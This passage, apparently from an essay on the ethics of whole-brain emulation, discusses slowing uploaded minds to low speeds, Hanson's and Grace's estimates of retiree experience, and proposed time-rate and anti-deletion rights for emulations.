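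A retiree gets as much experience for the same money at a slower speed, as long as memory remains a small part of the cost. Enough computing for one subjective year could be spread over one clock year or a thousand, and the slower speed is useful to someone who wants to see what happens next.

Econlib (2016) quotes Hanson's promise that uploads could have "a comfortable indefinite retirement", but says he greatly overstates how good their lives would be. The retirement might also feel short, because Hanson says the whole era of uploads may last only a year or two of clock time. At a thousandth of human speed, a retiree would experience two clock years as about 17 and a half hours.

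At the slowest speeds worth paying for, retirement would hardly differ from a pause. Grace calculates that, at Hanson's middle estimate, someone who had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. If the uploads' economy lasted a thousand years, such a retiree would experience that as about three seconds. At these rates, Grace writes, "immortality looks a lot like dying". Whether it is better than dying depends almost entirely on what happens afterwards, as it does for a stored record.

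Hanson's retirees may at least have finished their working lives and have savings to spend. If the operator slows the pianist down against her will, she has to live at a retiree's low speed when she is 30 and in the middle of a sonata.

### A right to run in real time

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports on a talk by Anders Sandberg about the ethics of emulating brains. One issue was whether a human emulation has "time-rate rights", meaning a right to run in real time so that it can interact properly with people outside the computer. Sandberg also asked when it would be right to end an emulation, or whether to store it indefinitely.

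On the shared computer, a right to human speed would rule out slowing the pianist to a thousandth of that speed. It would also limit the population, because a hundred minds at human speed use the whole machine and one more would slow everyone down. It might still allow minds to take turns, depending on how long the turns were. Nobody in a conversation would notice a pause of a thousandth of a second, but a six-month pause could make the pianist miss her friend's wedding.

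A right not to be slowed down would protect an emulation very little without a right against deletion. It would be absurd to forbid the operator to slow her down but let the operator delete her. The author had earlier proposed a list of rights for conscious emulations, including a right not to be shut down against one's will, and wants to add time-rate rights to it.

If the right is meant to let minds spend time with others, human speed might be the wrong standard. The pianist's friends may all be on the machine, and if they ran at ten times human speed, running at human speed would cut her off from them. Hanson expects uploads to cluster at speeds about eight times apart, with separate districts for each speed and higher status for faster minds. Retirees would not appear in the default view of shared spaces, though others could ask to see them.

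Slow minds might also have less political power. Hanson thinks giving each upload one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. Under that system, if the operator slowed the pianist to a thousandth of human speed, she would have a thousandth of a vote on whether to speed her up again.
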